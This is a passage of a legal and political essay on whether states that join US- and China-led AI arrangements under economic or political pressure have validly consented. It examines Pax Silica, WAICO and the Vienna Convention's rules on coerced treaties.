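# Pressured Accession to AI Arrangements: Coercion, Unequal Treaties and State Consent

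## What it means for a state to join an AI arrangement under pressure

Pressured accession means joining an international arrangement under economic, political or technological pressure from a stronger state. The term leaves open whether the pressure amounted to coercion, meaning a threat serious enough to deprive the agreement of its moral or legal force. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about such cases, mostly over peace treaties and trade concessions, and AI arrangements are now creating new ones. The United States and China are each recruiting other states into a separate arrangement, and each controls things those states need, including chips, markets and minerals.

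The clearest case so far is a letter that the US State Department drafted in the summer of 2026. Reuters reviewed the draft and described it on 14 August, in a story that also ran as AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). The letter was meant to tell governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a short declaration of June 2026, that they had to choose sides. The draft described joining Pax Silica, the US-led framework on AI, chip and mineral supply chains, as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and ruled out combining it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not mention China by name, but a US official who spoke to Reuters anonymously did.

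The drafters threatened to exclude a state from the American coalition if it also joined the Chinese framework. The passages Reuters quoted do not mention withholding chips, raising tariffs or cutting aid. Losing membership in the coalition differs from losing goods a state already buys, but how much it differs depends on what the coalition controls.

The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials meant to send it or whether they would change it first. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Diarra (2026), in *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition*, still described the letter as unsent on 17 August, and it is unclear whether any version was ever sent. The draft is therefore good evidence of what some officials in Washington were prepared to say, but not of what any foreign government heard.

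Reuters took the figure of 35 addressees from the number of signatories of the June statement, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, count the United States among those 35, which would leave 34 foreign governments. Roughly ten of them had signed the June statement but never joined Pax Silica. For those states, the letter would have served more as a notice of the terms of entry than as a warning to members.

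Chinese commentators immediately called the US push coercive. Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, an article in the state-run Global Times, wrote of a "coercive alignment requirement". They quoted Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, who accused the United States of drawing "a digital curtain" through the world market and of making a take-it-or-leave-it demand. Another of their experts, Hu Qimu, argued that separate supply chains would be expensive and hard to run. *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) gives a milder Chinese position, that making countries choose sides would slow global progress and serve nobody. These are political objections from an interested party. Neither Li nor Hu argues that a signature given under such pressure would lack legal effect. Whether that argument is available depends on what a signature does in law.

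### How a state becomes bound

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies how states make, interpret and end treaties. It treats as a treaty any written agreement that states conclude under international law, whatever its title. A state can consent to a treaty in several ways, three of which are relevant here.

Signing a treaty binds a state at once if the treaty provides for this or the negotiators otherwise agreed to it. More often, signing is provisional. It shows that the government accepts the text and intends to proceed, and it obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but the state can still decide not to be bound. The state later ratifies the treaty by confirming to the other parties that it consents, usually after its parliament or cabinet has approved. A state that did not sign can accede to a treaty that others have already negotiated,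 normally in a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. Even after a state ratifies or accedes, the treaty still has to enter into force, which commonly happens once an agreed number of states have ratified.

In a typical example of this caution, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2024/414* (2023) approved the signing of a convention on the Union's behalf "subject to its conclusion at a later date". The interval between signing and conclusion helps a state under pressure considerably, because its ministers can sign and then delay, its legislature can refuse the text, and the stronger party has to keep up the pressure for months instead of days.

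A political declaration has no such interval. Its signatories do not intend to create legal rights and duties, and the wording usually makes this clear. A treaty uses "shall" and includes clauses on entry into force, disputes and withdrawal, while a declaration uses verbs like "intend", "seek" or "support". If a participant later does the opposite, the others can complain or retaliate politically, but they have no legal claim. A participant can also leave at any time.

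Most of what governments have agreed about AI is of this second kind. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on global AI governance, calls the international response "overwhelmingly non-binding" and very uneven. It cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred other states belonged to none.

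Officials use treaty language for declarations when it suits them. The State Department published remarks by Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs who runs Pax Silica, on the "accession" of Kazakhstan. Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026) reports that the European Commission signed a "declaration of accession". Strictly speaking, neither Kazakhstan nor the Commission acceded to anything, because there was no treaty. The Commission's whole procedure was to send a senior official to Washington, with a mandate from the Council, to sign. Calling this "accession" makes a declaration sound more binding than it is. In *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Stanciuc (2026) argues that the draft letter was supposed to make up for the framework's lack of binding force.

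An agreement is valid if it binds in law, and legitimate if those who made it had the right to bind the others. It can have either quality without the other. Chesterman recalls that some international lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention over Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate", and that Russia later cited those arguments for its annexation of Crimea and its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That example concerns force rather than treaties, but it shows the risk of appealing to legitimacy when the law produces the wrong result, since the stronger side can make the same appeal.

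In the Philippines, by contrast, the formal act of joining is in order, but the arrangement is still disputed. The government joined Pax Silica on 16 April 2026, and on the same day the State Department outlined plans for an economic security zone of 16.2 square kilometres in New Clark City, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* recounts. Protesters gathered outside the US embassy in Manila in August. By November, tens of thousands were demonstrating against the hub, according to Maxwell (2026) in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*. The protests do not affect the government's power to sign, but they do bear on whether the people who will live beside the zone have agreed to it in any sense that ought to count. Because the declaration needs no ratification, it gives those people no opportunity to agree or refuse.

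A treaty that is void has no legal force from the start. Pax Silica as a whole is a declaration and never had legal force, so it cannot become void, however hard one government pressed another to sign it. Arguments about pressure to sign a declaration therefore have to be about legitimacy. The law on coerced treaties is relevant only to AI arrangements that are treaties, which are the founding agreement of the Chinese organisation, the trade agreements that the United States has signed with Malaysia and Cambodia, and any future instrument such as the draft superintelligence agreement.

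### Pax Silica

The US government launched Pax Silica in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, lists seven original signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long. The signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek", but they never write that anyone "shall" do anything. They want to reduce excessive dependencies, coordinate against dumping and other non-market practices, screen investments, and build trusted data centres and networks. They also see the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which is the closest the text comes to export controls. One sentence sets out what members can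 hope for in return, a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology.

The Declaration has no clause on leaving or on membership of other groups, and it does not mention China. A government that read it before signing would have found references to reliable partners and could have guessed who was not one, but it would not have found a rule of exclusivity. The State Department's drafters later proposed in their letter to read that rule into the Declaration, with expulsion as the penalty. Probably the most awkward fact about the letter is that states had not accepted this term when they signed.

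The coalition grew quickly in the first half of 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues' briefing, ten new partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, bringing the number of signatories to 24, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Combining the ten partners in the briefing with the members named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) gives this list: Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Panama, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. ITIF put the total at 25 in August.

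One would not expect most signatories of the Pax Silica declaration to be easily intimidated. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a way to strengthen supply chains and open business opportunities, and there is no reason to think that the EU signed against its will. If there was any pressure, some signatories would have faced more of it than others.

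The same summit produced the AI Opportunity Statement, formally the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It is looser still, and a state could sign it without taking on any legally enforceable obligation to the United States. The signatories favour "pro-innovation regulation", plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and intend to expand access to compute (the chips and data centres on which AI models run). They also say they will look into exporting "our AI stack" together. Supporters of open models could sign comfortably, since the statement welcomes both open-source and closed-source models, provided they are "trusted".

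On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at what Helberg called a founders' retreat. They were the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technology and critical infrastructure that need protection. The technology includes materials, software and know-how whose theft could give a hostile actor military or economic leverage, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and data systems. The governments also proposed five working groups and called for stronger enforcement of national rules. The State Department said that the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

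Even so, the new text has no more legal force than the old one. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it introduces no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations by itself, and leaves specific measures to later decisions. But the coalition now has an inner group of ten that defines what counts as sensitive, and an outer group that did not sign, which includes most of the newer and smaller members. If working groups of the ten end up deciding who receives which technology, the states outside will face standards they did not help write. That is a guess, and so far the working groups are only a proposal.

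The material benefits of membership are also mostly promises. Reuters mentions access to shared investment opportunities. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also described a commitment of up to $50 million for a planned cargo verification system, starting with Panama's ports and customs, but the public grant listing gave estimated funding of zero. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but criticizes the lack of clear public-private partnerships so far and calls for some by the first anniversary. A state that feared exclusion in the autumn of 2026 would have feared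 losing future access more than any benefit it already had.

Chinese reactions to the San Francisco text followed the same pattern as in August. The foreign ministry repeated that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a Science and Technology Daily staff editorial of 24 November, objected to attaching "political conditions to technological cooperation". Each side now uses the word "coercion" for the other's conduct. The ten signatories had written that it was important to address economic coercion, and few readers will have taken this to include the signatories' own conduct.

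### WAICO

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping took up the proposal at the APEC summit that autumn. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The founders include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia. The Reuters account in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and reports that the 29 include ten African and twelve Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

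Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed within weeks, signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Their signatures brought the total to at least 34.

An agreement that sets up an intergovernmental organisation would ordinarily be read as a treaty, so the rules described above apply to WAICO's founding agreement in a way that they do not apply to Pax Silica. A state that wanted to argue that it was coerced into joining WAICO would at least have a legal instrument to challenge. It is less clear how far the founders are already bound. Xinhua wrote that the states became founding members by signing, but treaties of this type usually require ratification too. If this one does, some of the 29 may not be bound yet.

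What a state accepts by joining WAICO depends on the agreement's text, which does not seem to be public, including its rules on admission, voting, dues and withdrawal. The withdrawal rules matter most for consent. Under the Vienna Convention, if a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give twelve months' notice. Leaving WAICO may therefore take longer than leaving the Pax Silica Declaration, which a signatory can simply stop following.

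Public sources also give little detail about what the organisation will ask of its members. The summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, stresses the purposes of the UN Charter and extensive consultation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the objectives as wider international cooperation, more access to AI technologies and services, and safe and ethical AI. Access is the attraction for poorer members. Qi and Yin report that China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, though they do not say that a country has to join WAICO to get them.

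There is also no sign so far of an exclusivity rule on the Chinese side. A month before the signing, Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China "welcomes all parties to join". China gives up little by being open while it is building up membership. Even so, it has invited everyone to join its treaty, whereas the Americans have considered treating a non-binding declaration as exclusive.

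### What each power could withhold

Both invitations have a great deal of economic weight behind them. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose report Tanner and colleagues summarise, found that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

Chip licences are the most direct American instrument. The US government decides which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips, and it has changed its policy often enough for buyers to notice. In December 2025 it authorised exports of Nvidia's H200 to approved customers in China itself. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* interprets this as a sign that Washington now cares more about leading at the frontier than about slowing its rivals. The page carrying MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries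 Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also has a headline about the United States relaxing chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates after that country's support in the Iran conflict. If the headline is right about the cause, political loyalty does affect licensing, but that loyalty was military, and the headline does not mention Pax Silica.

Tariffs and access to the American market are the other major means of pressure. President Trump began a tariff war in 2025, and every trading partner has since had to consider the possibility of higher duties. The agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia were made under these conditions.

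China's strongest leverage is its near-monopoly over several minerals that chipmakers and other manufacturers need, which Reuters reports it used to retaliate in the tariff war. Its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give it a gentler kind of influence. They attract users who cannot afford American systems or do not trust them, and a government that has built its public services on one would not want to lose access to the next version. But a threat to withhold them would be limited, because nobody can recall weights that have already been downloaded.

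Control over future releases is more promising as leverage, and the Chinese government has at least considered using it. Reuters reported in August that the government was weighing limits on overseas access to some leading models.

Both governments clearly have these instruments, but there is much less evidence that either has used them to make a state join an AI arrangement than the rhetoric on both sides suggests. The only documented pressure tied to membership is the August draft, together with an anonymous official's comment on it that "you can't have it both ways". This shows that the draft's writers, at least, intended to make membership exclusive. It does not show that anyone threatened a government with the loss of chips, and the draft was aimed at keeping states out of the rival group at least as much as at getting them into this one.

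China's use of minerals to apply pressure is also documented, but as retaliation for tariffs. Reports of WAICO's founding describe invitations and training places, but no threats. This is only weak evidence that no threats were made, because private messages between governments rarely reach the press within a few months.

The rest is inference, though some of it is reasonable. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that some observers in the Indian debate saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain. A finance minister who reads the Declaration's promise of access for "trusted partners" will infer, without any official saying so, that other states may be denied it. But this kind of pressure is hard to establish, since the same facts would fit a state that joined simply because it wanted chips. Many governments also seem in no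 hurry to choose between arrangements. Science and Technology Daily cites a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found that many middle powers were responding to the contest over AI rules by joining all the competing arrangements.

### Five views of pressured consent

How much any of this matters depends on what one thinks consent requires, and there are five main positions. On the narrow reading of the Vienna Convention, only the threat or use of force voids a treaty, so a state that joins for fear of losing access to chips has still legally consented. On the wide reading, economic or political pressure can also void a treaty if it is grave enough to take away the state's freedom to refuse. The Chinese tradition of unequal treaties condemns agreements that a stronger state imposed on a weaker one, or whose obligations fall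 mostly on one side. Philosophers who write about coerced consent ask whether the stronger party was entitled to do what it proposed, and whether it threatened to leave the other worse off than some baseline against which the proposal is measured. The fifth position is that even heavy pressure can be justified when all states share a serious enough danger and holdouts would expose everyone else to it.

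## The view that only threats of force void a treaty

On the narrow reading, coercion frees a state from a treaty only if someone threatened the officials who gave its consent, or threatened or used armed force against the state itself. Articles 51 and 52 of the Vienna Convention cover these two cases, and no other article makes coercion a ground of invalidity.

Before the First World War, most lawyers accepted that a state could be forced into a treaty. Yáñez-Barnuevo, who belonged to the Spanish delegation when states negotiated the Convention, explains the older doctrine in *La nulidad de los tratados impuestos mediante coacción ilícita, en perspectiva histórica* (2022). Violence against the person who signed made a treaty void, but violence against the state did not, because states had a sovereign right to go to war and could therefore keep what they won. The doctrine changed after states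 outlawed war, first in the Paris Pact of 1928 and then more thoroughly in the UN Charter of 1945, because it made little sense to forbid an invasion and still enforce the treaty that the invader had extracted.

Article 52 thus grew out of the ban on force much more than out of any general theory that states must consent freely. Supporters of the narrow reading can cite this history. If the rule exists to stop invaders from profiting, there is no obvious reason to apply it to a tariff.

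### Threats against the negotiator

Under Article 51, a state's expression of consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative "through acts or threats directed against him". The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the text, wrote in its commentary that the threat has to affect the representative as an individual. This includes threats to harm the representative or a relative, or to ruin the representative's career by exposing a private indiscretion. The Commission also mentioned foreign powers that had coerced members of legislatures to get a treaty ratified, so the victim need not be a diplomat.

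The standard example is Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, who met Hitler and his ministers at night in March 1939. *Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a scholarly commentary, quotes the French ambassador's account that Göring and Ribbentrop chased Hácha and his foreign minister round the table where the documents lay and kept putting pens in their hands. Humphrey Waldock, the Commission's rapporteur on treaties, later told his colleagues that the Germans had locked the two men up without food and threatened them constantly until they signed. The treaty made Bohemia and Moravia a German protectorate. France and the Soviet Union disputed its validity at once.

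Hitler also threatened to bomb Prague, a threat against the country that would today fall under Article 52. The Commission admitted that one cannot always separate the two kinds of coercion when the victim is a head of state. If the Germans had instead treated Hácha courteously and threatened only to bomb Prague, Article 52 would apply but Article 51 would not. If they had threatened only to boycott Czech exports, neither article would apply on the narrow reading, even if the boycott would have ruined the country.

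Article 51 restricts the target of the threat much more than the means. The commentary's historical cases include Haiti in 1915, where an American cabinet secretary reportedly threatened to occupy the country and withhold the salaries of the president, ministers and other officials unless they ratified a treaty. A modern equivalent might be a threat to freeze a trade minister's foreign bank accounts. That could well leave the minister's signature without legal effect, whereas a threat to freeze the central bank's reserves would not.

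It seems odd that a threat to a minister's savings can void a treaty when a threat to the nation's savings does not. The usual explanation is that a state can act only through its representatives. A minister who signs to protect himself no longer represents the state, so the state has not consented. If he signs to protect the economy, he is still doing his job, though under bad conditions. I don't find this fully satisfying, since the public suffers either way, but it does explain why the law treats the smaller threat as the more serious defect.

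### Threats against the state

Article 52 voids any treaty "procured by the threat or use of force" in breach of the principles of international law embodied in the UN Charter. A state that relies on it has to prove that there was a threat or use of force, that it was illegal and that it led to the treaty.

Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, takes force to mean armed force, as in the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. A threat of force is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal. Having a powerful army and being willing to use it is not necessarily a threat, so a small state cannot void a treaty merely because its partner has a stronger army.

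The force must also be unlawful, which excludes force used in self-defence or authorised by the Security Council. A country that repels an invader can therefore impose some terms on it, provided it stays within the limits of self-defence. Article 75 makes a related reservation for obligations that fall on an aggressor state as a result of measures taken under the Charter. Bothe (1967), in *Consequences of the Prohibition of the Use of Force*, noted that the draft version of the article only marks what the Convention leaves unregulated.

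The words "procured by" require the force to have caused the treaty. If the state would have concluded the same treaty anyway, the force is irrelevant. Rasmussen argues for a stricter test, borrowed from the law on reparations, under which the link must be direct and certain. In Rasmussen's example, one state invades another, the war stalls, and both armies go home. Much later the two governments settle their border dispute, and the former invader gets some of what it wanted. Without the invasion they might never have negotiated, but Rasmussen would uphold the treaty if nobody was threatening to resume the war and both sides stood to gain. Under this test, coercion would be harder to prove the more time had passed since the fighting. The Convention doesn't define the causal test, so Rasmussen's version is a proposal, not settled law.

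### What follows if a treaty is void

Hersch Lauterpacht, an earlier rapporteur, wanted coerced treaties to be void regardless of the victim's wishes, while his successors Gerald Fitzmaurice and Waldock would have let the coerced state decide whether to cancel them. The Commission sided with Lauterpacht, reasoning that the ban on force concerns every state, so the victim alone should not be able to forgive a breach. A victim that later wanted to keep the arrangement could make a new treaty once it was free of the threat and legally equal to the other side.

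Under Article 44(5), the parties cannot remove the offending clauses from a coerced treaty and keep the rest, so the victim also loses the clauses it liked. Article 69 confirms that the treaty's provisions have no legal force. Any party except the coercing one may ask the others to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed if the parties had not acted on the treaty. Acts that such a party performed in good faith before anyone raised the invalidity do not become unlawful merely because the treaty was void.

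Under Article 69(4), if one state's consent to a multilateral treaty is invalid, the consequences of invalidity apply only between that state and the other parties, and the treaty can continue among the rest. The Commission considered the case of a single state forced to join such a treaty, but did not add a paragraph on it because it thought that state's consent was plainly void.

Getting anyone to accept that a treaty is void is harder. Under Articles 65 and 66, a party notifies the others of its claim and normally waits at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one within twelve months, either can start conciliation. The conciliators can only make recommendations. The Convention gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules no treaty may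 depart from, but not over ordinary disputes about Article 52.

Rasmussen points out that if a treaty stayed in force until this procedure ended, the coercing state could defeat Article 52 by ignoring the conciliators. Rasmussen would therefore allow states to refuse recognition before any ruling if they believe the treaty was coerced, but require them to refuse it only after an authoritative ruling. This seems a sensible compromise, though it leaves much to the judgement of governments with their own interests in the dispute.

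### How economic pressure stayed out of Article 52

The Commission did not define force as armed force. Some of its members wanted the article to cover other kinds of pressure, "such as a threat to strangle the economy of a country". The majority kept the Charter's language and left the exact scope to later practice. The narrow reading would be plausible but hardly secure if it rested on the Commission's text alone, and its supporters rely more on later events.

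In the spring of 1968, at the first session of the conference that produced the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), nineteen states proposed to make the article read "force, including economic or political pressure". They included Afghanistan, Algeria, India, Kenya, Pakistan and Yugoslavia. According to Rasmussen, the Soviet bloc and the Global South favoured the wider wording, and most industrialised democracies opposed it.

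The delegates debated the article on 2 and 3 May 1968. The Dutch delegation then suggested postponing the decision while governments tried to agree on a separate declaration. On 7 May it introduced a draft declaration, which the committee adopted without a formal vote. At the same meeting the delegates learned that the nineteen sponsors would not press their amendment.

The delegates never voted on the wider meaning of force, although Rasmussen writes that the conference considered and rejected it. The roll call that day, which ended with 49 in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions, was on a different amendment. It replaced "the principles of the Charter" with "the principles of international law embodied in the Charter". Still, the sponsors accepted a condemnation in place of a text that would have made economic pressure a ground for voiding treaties. As experienced diplomats, they very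 likely noticed the difference.

In the *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, the states at the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties solemnly condemned pressure "in any form, whether military, political, or economic" when one state uses it to coerce another into a treaty. They also deplored that states had sometimes had to conclude treaties under such pressure.

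But they did not write in the Declaration that a treaty obtained by economic pressure is void, or even that the victim may challenge it. They also made the Declaration part of the conference's Final Act, which a state does not ratify by ratifying the Convention. Under Article 42(1), a party may challenge the validity of a treaty only by applying the Convention, so a ground that appears only in the Declaration does not qualify. At most, the Declaration can help an interpreter decide what "force" means in Article 52, but the withdrawn amendment is then evidence against reading the word to cover a trade embargo.

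### Iceland's complaint about the Royal Navy

The leading judgment on coerced treaties concerns a 1961 exchange of notes in which Britain and Iceland settled a dispute over fishing limits. Britain accepted a 12-mile Icelandic zone. Iceland agreed to give six months' notice of any further extension and to let either side take a dispute about it to the International Court of Justice. When Britain did so in 1972, Iceland's foreign minister wrote to the Court that the two governments had exchanged the notes under "extremely difficult circumstances", when the Royal Navy "had been using force" to oppose the 12-mile limit.

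The International Court of Justice (1973) treated this as "a veiled charge of duress". The Court readily accepted that, under contemporary law, an agreement concluded under the threat or use of force is void. The Convention did not enter into force until 1980, so the Court was describing general international law and citing Article 52 as recognition of it.

The judges rejected the accusation for lack of proof. They held that a court could not consider so serious a charge on the basis of "a vague general charge unfortified by evidence in its support". After reviewing the talks, they also concluded that the two governments had negotiated "on the basis of perfect equality and freedom of decision". In October 1960 Iceland's own representatives had proposed sending disputes to arbitration, and a week later they said they could accept the Court instead. They resisted the phrase "at the request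 of either party" for about two months before agreeing to it in February 1961. The Icelandic government then explained the terms to its parliament and itself registered the agreement with the United Nations.

"Perfect equality" overstates what that record shows. A government that negotiates over a clause for weeks with foreign warships off its coast may still have been unable to refuse the whole agreement. But Iceland had not connected any naval action to any concession, and the Court was right to want more evidence than a sentence in a letter, though it did not specify how much more. Dated threats, diplomatic cables and successive drafts would be the obvious evidence to start with, and a government that expects to complain later should keep them.

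Nobody in the case alleged economic coercion, so the judges had no reason to decide whether it could void a treaty. They mentioned only force when they stated the rule, which is consistent with the narrow reading but does not establish it.

### Why keep the rule narrow?

States almost never bargain as equals. Antonio Riquelme, a Spanish jurist whom Yáñez-Barnuevo quotes, observed in 1849 that if any lack of freedom were enough to void a treaty, one could allege some moral coercion against nearly every treaty. He wanted to void treaties only for extraordinary violence, such as a treacherous invasion. The same reasoning applies to trade. Every state with a large market can close it to a smaller partner, and both sides know this before talks begin. If that knowledge made a treaty void, few trade treaties would be valid.

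A second reason for caution is the severity of the remedy. A coerced treaty is void in its entirety and from the beginning, so other governments and companies that relied on it can find that their arrangements had no legal basis. A rule with such effects needs a fairly clear test. Governments can usually recognize an armed attack, despite some disputed cases, but they have no comparable way to tell a hard bargain from an economic threat that goes too far. The Charter generally forbids the use of force, whereas international law leaves states largely free to choose their trading partners, subject to their treaties and the rule against intervening in each other's affairs.

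The Commission used a version of this argument to defend Article 52. Some jurists feared that governments would invent claims of coercion to escape inconvenient treaties. The Commission answered that if coercion meant only force in violation of the Charter, the rule would be no easier to abuse than other grounds of invalidity. That answer would be much weaker for a rule that also covered economic pressure, since almost any government could point to some.

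Weak states also have an interest in being able to bind themselves. A poor country that wants investment or chips has to make promises that the other side believes. If it could always cite its poverty to withdraw them, the richer state might demand more security in advance or refuse to deal. This objection is weaker against a rule limited to extreme pressure, but the parties would still have to guess what a tribunal would later consider extreme.

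The oldest argument concerns war. Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, an eighteenth-century jurist whom Rasmussen quotes, reasoned that if a defeated state could repudiate its peace treaty, the victor would have no safe course except the enemy's "total and entire destruction". This reasoning would also count against Article 52, since peace treaties are the treaties most likely to result from force. The drafters accepted that drawback for unlawful force because they wanted to make aggression unprofitable. A possible treaty between Russia and Ukraine shows how serious the drawback might be.

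### The dispute over a Russia-Ukraine peace treaty

Rasmussen argues that Article 52 would void a treaty in which Ukraine gave up territory or made other concessions to end Russia's invasion, because Russia used unlawful force and would still be threatening more when the treaty was signed. A lasting ceasefire before the negotiations could weaken the causal link between the force and a later agreement enough to make that agreement valid. Security Council approval might also help, on the disputed view that the Council can in effect authorise force retroactively. Even then, Rasmussen regards the ban on annexing territory by force as a separate peremptory norm that the Council cannot set aside.

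To test whether states respect the rule, Rasmussen collected 55 peace agreements from 41 conflicts since 1945. An authoritative body such as the Court or the Security Council had found the use of force unlawful in 22 of the 55 cases, and Rasmussen judged it plausibly unlawful in 24 more. Until the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, none of the agreements formalised the kind of concessions by a victim to an aggressor that Article 52 was meant to prevent. Aggressors that kept territory tended to hold it without a treaty that gave them title.

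That pattern is impressive, but the rule did not necessarily cause it. Rasmussen left out conflicts that ended without a peace agreement, so the survey does not measure how many wars continued or froze because no lawful settlement was available. Rasmussen acknowledges that strict enforcement may prolong some wars but defends it, arguing that rewarding one aggressor would encourage others.

Nacar (2026), in *Could VCLT 52 Block a Peace Treaty Entailing Territory Transfer*, argues that lawyers have misread Article 52 as an absolute ban on territorial settlements after a war. On this view, the article concerns how a state obtained a treaty, and a transfer of land does not by itself invalidate the treaty. Nacar gives more weight to the principle that states must keep their agreements.

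Rasmussen too would uphold some post-war treaties, if the force had receded far enough before the parties agreed, so the two positions differ mainly over how readily to presume that a treaty signed after an invasion resulted from it. If lawyers cannot settle that question after an invasion, they would have far more trouble deciding whether a delayed export licence led a state to sign. This difficulty is probably the best practical argument for the narrow rule, although the rule would also deny relief to a state whose economy had in fact collapsed under an embargo.

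### Which AI arrangements the rule covers

Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement are declarations, not treaties, so the Convention does not cover them. Obtaining a signature on either at gunpoint would have broken other rules of international law, but Articles 51 and 52 would not have applied.

The Convention covers WAICO's founding agreement, assuming the text creates legal obligations, because Article 5 extends the rules to treaties that establish international organisations. If a member could prove that it was forced to join by a threat of attack, its consent would be invalid, and WAICO could continue without that member. A state that has only signed can usually decline to ratify.

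A tribunal that ruled on the boundary between Dubai and Sharjah in 1981 held that Articles 51 and 52 of the Vienna Convention reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the Convention. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. If the tribunal was right, the rules in those articles still apply to its trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia.

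On the narrow reading, though, no amount of economic pressure satisfies Article 52. A government that refuses to license chips for export neither uses nor threatens armed force, whether it delays a single shipment or cuts off a whole country. Article 41 of the Charter supports this distinction by listing the interruption of economic relations among measures "not involving the use of armed force". A threat to bomb a data centre or sink the ships that carry the chips would count as a threat of force.

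A threat to withdraw military protection is harder to classify. Suppose an ally tells a small state that it will withdraw its troops unless the state joins a binding AI agreement. The ally has threatened to stop defending the state, not to attack it, so the narrow reading would still treat the accession as valid. But if the state has a hostile neighbour, its government might fear the withdrawal far more than any tariff.

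## The view that economic pressure can also void a treaty

Supporters of the wide reading argue that treaties bind states because states consent to them. A government that signs to prevent a famine has arguably consented no more than one that signs to prevent an air raid. Article 51 of the Vienna Convention already reflects part of this reasoning, since a signature obtained by blackmailing a negotiator has no legal effect, even without armed force.

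Several of the nineteen states that tried to add economic pressure to Article 52 in 1968 were former colonies. They had reason to think that a ban on military coercion would do little for them if a rich state could get the same concession by closing its market. Del Negro (2017), in *The validity of treaties concluded under coercion of the state*, develops this complaint using Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of scholarship that studies how international law served colonial powers and still disadvantages poorer states. Del Negro argues that the drafting of Article 52 undermined the concept of consent and helped to entrench power politics, but that there is still "some elbow room" for a wider interpretation. The pressure would have to amount to "true coercion", so a state could not escape a treaty merely because it was poor when it signed.

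In *Unequal Treaties Revisited*, Ding (2026) applies the complaint about economic pressure to the trade agreements that the United States made with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025. Ding argues that states now coerce each other mainly with tariffs, market access and supply chains, while the Vienna Convention's rule on coercion still concerns military force. Ding accepts that most lawyers read that rule, Article 52, as limited to armed force.

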